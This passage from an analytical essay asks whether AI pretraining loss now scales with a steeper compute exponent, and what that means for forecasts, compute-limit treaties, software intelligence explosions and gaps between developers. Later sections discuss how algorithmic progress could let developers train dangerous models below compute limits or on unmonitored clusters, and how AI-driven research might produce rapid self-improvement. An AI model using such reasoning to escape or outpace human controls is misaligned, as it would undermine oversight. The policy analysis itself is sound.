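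Other assumptions are less favourable to a constant exponent. With a floor of 0.60, the recent model would need about 28 times GPT-4's compute, which is still believable. With a floor of 0.50 but an exponent of 0.05, it would need more than 300 times as much, and a constant exponent would seem implausible unless algorithms had improved much faster than threefold a year.

The plateau also fits this account. If algorithms kept improving while loss stayed flat, OpenAI must have been using the gains to train cheaper base models rather than better ones. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article published by Transformer in the autumn of 2025, explains why it might have done so. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 processors at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months, and the company also needed them to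 serve users and run experiments. Researchers had meanwhile found cheaper ways to improve models after pretraining. Epoch AI's researchers expected, before the break, that GPT-6 would resume the growth in pretraining compute, so the idea of a delayed scale-up was not invented afterwards to explain the break.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, in February 2025. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives GPT-4.5's loss as 0.876. GPT-4o, from 2024, was at 0.904. thezvi notes that GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5, so the early part of the 2026 fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had reached a year earlier by using more compute. The further fall to 0.76 went well below that level, so a return to it cannot explain the whole fall.

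According to IT之家, Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and many used much less. That is below the range implied by Epoch AI's estimates of the hardware behind GPT-4.5. Better algorithms and data probably account for much of these models' performance. But Anthropic's largest models, which are the ones that matter for the frontier, may have used 10^26 FLOP or more. We also can't tell from this figure whether the improvements would have helped a smaller model by the same factor.

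### Could the measurement be at fault?

Changing the tokenizer can change the loss even if the predictions are equally good. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k with GPT-4o. thezvi reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model has a loss per token about 5 percent higher, or roughly 0.05 at these levels.

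An uncorrected change of this kind would have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Adding 0.05 over the years before the break would raise the earlier rate from 0.022 to around 0.037 a year and shrink the acceleration from sevenfold to about fourfold. Some acceleration would remain because the tokenizer switch happened in 2024, long before the break. Reporting bits per byte would remove the problem, because this measure divides the total loss on a text by the text's length in bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

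The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be a measurement artefact. thezvi, who reported the suggestion, doubts it but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. Microsoft has since tested its own model MAI-2 Base on the same data with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because a second company has reached losses far below OpenAI's old plateau, the fall is less likely to come from a peculiarity of OpenAI's training data. A problem with the test set, however, would affect both companies.

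Differences in training data are a more serious complication. OpenAI cautions that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. By the same logic, a newer model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, would do better on this test than its general ability warrants. Better data can also bring real progress, and Patel and Han found that it helped more than better model recipes in small-scale pretraining. In the equation, a change of data could alter A, M or α. Loss on one collection of code is not enough to distinguish these effects, so even a confirmed rise in the exponent there might not hold for other text.

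### Capability indices broke at different times

Benchmark scores also began improving faster, but not at the same time as OpenAI's pretraining loss. Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

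OpenAI's loss was almost flat during that period. The table below gives its models' losses and scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index, as IT之家 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, but its loss is only 0.002 lower. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show a similar but smaller gain, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to large-scale reinforcement learning. They raise the score at a given level of pretraining, but determining whether they grow with compute would require comparing small and large base models given the same reinforcement learning.

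The cause of the 2024 acceleration is hard to isolate because, as Epoch AI notes, heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. Progress sped up around then on three of the four capability measures Epoch AI examined. On the fourth, a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2, progress continued along a single straight line. Those tasks allow a model only five attempts and no external tools, which may be why the new training helped less.

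In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist separates the index by developer. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't change until late 2025, when it rose by a similar factor. nostalgebraist suspects that reasoning-focused reinforcement learning caused both accelerations, and that Anthropic adopted it on a large scale later than OpenAI did.

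METR reached a different conclusion after examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The shape of the trend does not show which explanation is right. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data quite well.

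All of these slopes are changes per year, so, like the loss curves, they mix growth in compute with better methods. Because the breaks are staggered across developers, an interaction test that gives all developers the same period effect would treat OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2025 as equally advanced in their methods. This could add to the selection bias in the compute slope.

When OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the capability indices showed no matching change in trend. In a research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, METR staff hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. OpenAI's models may have gained more from that ability in some years and more from pretraining in others, which would have kept the overall index steadier than either. If this is right, the exponent for loss could change without a visible change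 in benchmark trends, and benchmark trends could change while the exponent stayed the same.

### Loss against compute, generation by generation

Plotting loss against training compute for several model sizes within each generation would settle whether the exponent has risen. The frontier models alone are not enough, for the same reason that an interaction test needs a range of sizes in each period. The next table returns to the invented example with a floor of 0.50. Compute has grown tenfold since the break, and the new methods either are 14 times as efficient at every scale or have an exponent of 0.119 instead of 0.100.

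| Training compute, relative to the frontier at the break | Loss with the old methods | Loss if the new methods are 14 times as efficient | Loss if the new methods have the higher exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001× | 1.298 | 1.113 | 1.231 |
| 0.1× | 1.004 | 0.887 | 0.922 |
| 1× | 0.900 | 0.807 | 0.821 |
| 10× | 0.818 | 0.744 | 0.744 |

At the new frontier, the two accounts predict the same loss. One step down, their predictions differ by 0.014, which a slight difference in tuning or data could hide. At a ten-thousandth of the frontier's compute, they differ by 0.118. The smallest runs are therefore the best for telling the two accounts apart, and developers normally train such models when they plan a large one.

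For this comparison, each generation's small models should use that generation's full recipe but should not be distilled from a larger model, because distillation would flatten the line. All the models need the same test text and either the same tokenizer or a measure such as bits per byte. If two generations share a floor, the fit has five unknowns (E, plus a separate A and α for each generation), so it needs at least three model sizes per generation, and a reliable estimate would take more.

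Companies have commercial reasons to keep such data private. OpenAI hesitated to share even the losses because competitors could use them to judge where it stands, and loss against compute would also reveal how efficient its methods are. But the exponent doesn't depend on the unit of compute, so a developer could report each run's compute as a multiple of an undisclosed reference run for its generation, and outsiders could still compare the exponents.

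## What a fixed or a rising exponent implies for forecasts and compute limits

Suppose a new set of training methods is worth ten times the compute at 10^24 FLOP. If the compute slope stays the same, the methods are still worth ten times the compute at 10^27 FLOP. If they make the slope 25 percent steeper, their value grows as the fourth root of compute. Between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, that value rises by a factor of 1,000^0.25, or about 5.6, so the methods are worth about 56 times the compute at 10^27 FLOP.

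| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain if the slope is the same | Gain if the slope is 25% steeper |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10× | 0.3× |
| 10^21 | 10× | 1.8× |
| 10^24 | 10× | 10× |
| 10^27 | 10× | 56× |
| 10^30 | 10× | 320× |

The 809-model regression barely constrains the gain at 10^27 FLOP, because its 95 percent interval allows values from about 1 to more than 3,000.

### If compute growth slows

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, but limits on power, chips or money may eventually slow that growth. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms appear to add another factor of three, so effective compute grows 12-fold. The simplest forecast treats the two factors as independent, so if compute growth dropped to twofold, effective compute would still grow sixfold.

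With a steeper slope, some of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from running existing methods at larger scale. If current methods have a slope 25 percent steeper than the reference method, fourfold growth in compute is equivalent to 4^1.25, or 5.7-fold, growth with the reference method, and new ideas account for only the remaining factor of 2.1. If compute growth slows to twofold, the total falls from about 12 to 2^1.25 × 2.1, or about 5.

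Whitfill and colleagues model a different link between compute and algorithms. In their 2025 forecasting paper, researchers need compute to find better algorithms in the first place:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

The percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(−β)·E^λ, where E is the compute spent on experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that ideas become harder to find more quickly. A's growth rate is steady only if β times that rate equals λ times the growth rate of E, so algorithms end up improving at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

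In the model, training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research compute, so halving the exponential growth rate of that compute also halves that of effective compute. In the example, yearly growth in effective compute falls from 12-fold to √12, or about 3.5-fold.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute if compute grows 4× | If compute grows 2× |
|---|---|---|
| Same slope, discoveries independent of compute | 12× | 6.0× |
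| Slope 25% steeper, discoveries independent of compute | 12× | 5.0× |
| Same slope, discoveries dependent on compute | 12× | 3.5× |

The two mechanisms depend on different uses of compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a company that stopped enlarging its training runs but kept expanding its experiments would improve its algorithms as fast as before. It would, however, lose the extra gain that a steeper slope gives larger runs. If the company froze its experiments and kept enlarging its training runs, discoveries in the model would slow towards a halt, but a steeper slope would still widen the advantage of existing methods over older ones. Developers have generally expanded both uses together, so the mechanisms are hard to separate in the historical record.

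The model cannot represent a rising exponent, because algorithms and training compute enter it only as a product. To check this assumption, Whitfill and colleagues compared two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. One common slope explained 91 percent of the variation in log task length within the families, and 95 percent after they adjusted for how the developers had balanced parameters and data. This supports a roughly constant slope over four orders of magnitude of compute. But both families are Transformers from 2024, so the comparison provides little evidence about larger changes in method.

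The forecasts concern METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. They project that agents will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend would suggest. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

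These delays are sensitive to the shape of the curve. There are some hints in the data that the slope flattens at high compute, and when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability grew from two years to seven. They note that the delays would be shorter than in their main forecast if returns to compute were rising.

A bigger uncertainty is the assumption that experiments, not researchers, limit progress. Including human researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. AI systems that do research could matter more. METR has since attributed most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to them, which suggests that labour was limiting progress.

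### Limits on the size of training runs

Some proposals for restraining AI would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. A draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes how better algorithms would weaken such a limit. Developers could eventually train dangerous models below it, so governments would have to lower it. Developers could also train such models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett therefore expects that governments would also have to restrict some AI research for the limit to work for more than a few months.

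How soon they would need to do this depends on the rate of progress. The next table shows how long it would take before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match what a run of 10^26 FLOP achieves now, which would require a hundredfold gain in efficiency.

| Fall in the compute needed | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|
| 60× a year (the highest estimate Barnett cites) | 1.1 years |
| 20× a year (MIRI's central expectation for catch-up progress) | 1.5 years |
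| 3× a year (the lowest estimate Barnett cites, also used in the draft agreement) | 4.2 years |
| Halving every 13 months | 7.2 years |

The last row uses a figure from Forethought, which argues that a compute limit would last longer if most progress depends on scale. Using the LSTM and Transformer experiments, Forethought calculates that between 2017 and 2025 algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient at the growing compute of frontier models (doubling about every 7 months), but only 155 times as efficient at a fixed 10^18 FLOP (doubling about every 13 months). If this is right, a limit would erode more slowly than the threefold yearly rate implies, and the case for banning research alongside the limit is weaker.

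Forethought took these figures from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. The revised fits imply gains of roughly 8,000 and 160 times, which still correspond to doublings about every 7 and 13 months. The choice of dates affects the doubling times more than the revision does. Gundlach and colleagues count their gains from 2012 to 2023, which gives doubling times of about 11 and 18 months.

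A more serious problem is that 10^18 FLOP is a millionth of the proposed limit. At a fixed 10^24 FLOP, the revised fits imply a gain of about 14,000 times and a doubling time of 7 months, because the Transformer's advantage is much larger at that scale. Holding compute fixed makes past progress look slow only if the fixed amount is well below the scale at which researchers measured that progress.

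Forethought's argument is stronger for innovations that developers have already adopted. Under a compute limit, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing, and further progress would require new ideas. Apart from the Transformer and the better rule for sizing it, the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues count give a combined gain of only 2.6x over eight years, or a doubling about every six years.

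This excludes gains from better data and post-training, which could both continue under a compute limit. Gundlach and colleagues also describe progress as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. A compute limit might therefore work for years and then quickly stop working when someone finds a better architecture.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone would discover scale-dependent innovations under a compute limit. Gundlach and colleagues point out that these innovations can look unimpressive in small experiments, so a limit could prevent researchers from recognising them. In an earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett calculated the share of past innovations that researchers could have developed under various limits, and concluded that limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress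 dramatically. That method counts innovations without weighting them by their value, so the conclusion may not hold if a few of them produced most of the gains.

Even the most valuable algorithmic advances may not need large training runs. Josephson argued that the biggest advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A LessWrong commenter replied that the three largest advances identified in Josephson's article all began at tiny scale. The original Transformer used far less than 10^24 FLOP, so a limit at that level would not have prevented its discovery.

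Other proposals would let compute grow while slowing algorithmic research. *AI 2040*, for example, would raise the largest training runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Forethought thinks scale dependence would make algorithmic research harder to slow, because larger runs make good ideas more obvious. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a poor version of it would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin. An undiscovered method that doubles efficiency at 10^26 FLOP would multiply it by about 63 at 10^32 if its gain grows as the fourth root of compute. Researchers could easily miss a twofold gain among differences in tuning, but they would be very unlikely to miss a 63-fold gain.

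### Progress from software alone

If AI systems take over AI research, they might improve algorithms quickly enough to cause a rapid rise in capability without additional computing hardware. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Forethought argues that scale dependence could make it less or more likely.

It would be less likely if the future resembles the past. Past progress at constant compute was slower than the headline estimates suggest, so future progress at constant compute should be slower too. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

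capability = min(A, C)·C

A is again the quality of the algorithms and C is training compute. With C fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A equals C. Further improvements don't raise capability until someone builds more hardware.

The argument for a faster takeoff is that scale dependence makes past progress a less reliable guide to future progress. Forethought imagines that each level of compute has its own pool of possible improvements, which researchers can explore only once they have that much compute. The pool available at 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP could be far richer than the earlier ones. As an analogy, the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many things that no other primate can. But the next pool could also be poorer, so this is more a reason for greater uncertainty than for expecting fast progress.

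Cunningham and colleagues give another reason why the past may be a poor guide. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount, as some academic laboratories already do.

Their model also illustrates how much the rate at constant compute matters. In the model, software progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the actual increase is about 9 percent per point and think it is rising. The 15 percent threshold assumes that efficiency triples each year. If the same growth in research effort only doubled efficiency every 13 months, the threshold would be about 26 percent.

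A shortage of compute for experiments could also hold back an explosion, whether or not the exponent changes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula in which research needs both labour and compute. In one example with fixed compute, even unlimited AI labour speeds up progress by at most about 32 times. This ceiling on how quickly researchers find new algorithms is separate from scale dependence, which limits how much those algorithms help in a run of a given size.

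### Large and small developers

Suppose a company has 1,000 times as much compute as a rival, and both adopt a new method. If the method leaves the slope unchanged, the company still has 1,000 times as much effective compute. If the method makes the slope 25 percent steeper, the company's lead grows to about 5,600 times, measured in compute under the old method.

Whether the slope steepens also affects how much compute small and large developers need to match earlier results. In the opening example, a small developer needs 10^22 FLOP to match an old run of 10^23 FLOP if the slope is unchanged, and 2.5 × 10^22 if it is steeper. A large developer needs 10^26 FLOP to match an old run of 10^27 FLOP if the slope is unchanged, but only 4 × 10^25 if it is steeper.

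Gundlach and colleagues conclude that larger developers have gained much more from better algorithms than smaller ones. Josephson gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on more powerful H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek saved a great deal of compute, but Josephson notes that its most valuable methods work best at large scale. A developer can have much less compute than frontier developers and still have enough to benefit from these methods.

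The compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score has fallen sharply, which shows that much smaller models have also improved greatly. Mertens and colleagues conclude that proprietary techniques do more to fit existing capabilities into smaller, cheaper models than to extend the frontier.

These falls are compatible with a rising exponent, because a method can help small models a lot and large ones even more. Small models have also benefited from large ones through distillation, as Nvidia's Minitron did, so a method that works only at large scale can help small developers indirectly. The largest companies could extend their lead at the frontier even as last year's capabilities become cheap for everyone else.

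Cheaper capabilities lower prices, but Mertens and colleagues warn that they also make misuse easier. Epoch AI describes a scenario in which software progress is so fast that, soon after frontier models can help novices develop biological weapons, those novices can afford to train such models themselves. A rising exponent would delay this if the methods involved helped small training runs less than frontier estimates suggest. It would not stop someone from copying a finished model or distilling a larger one.
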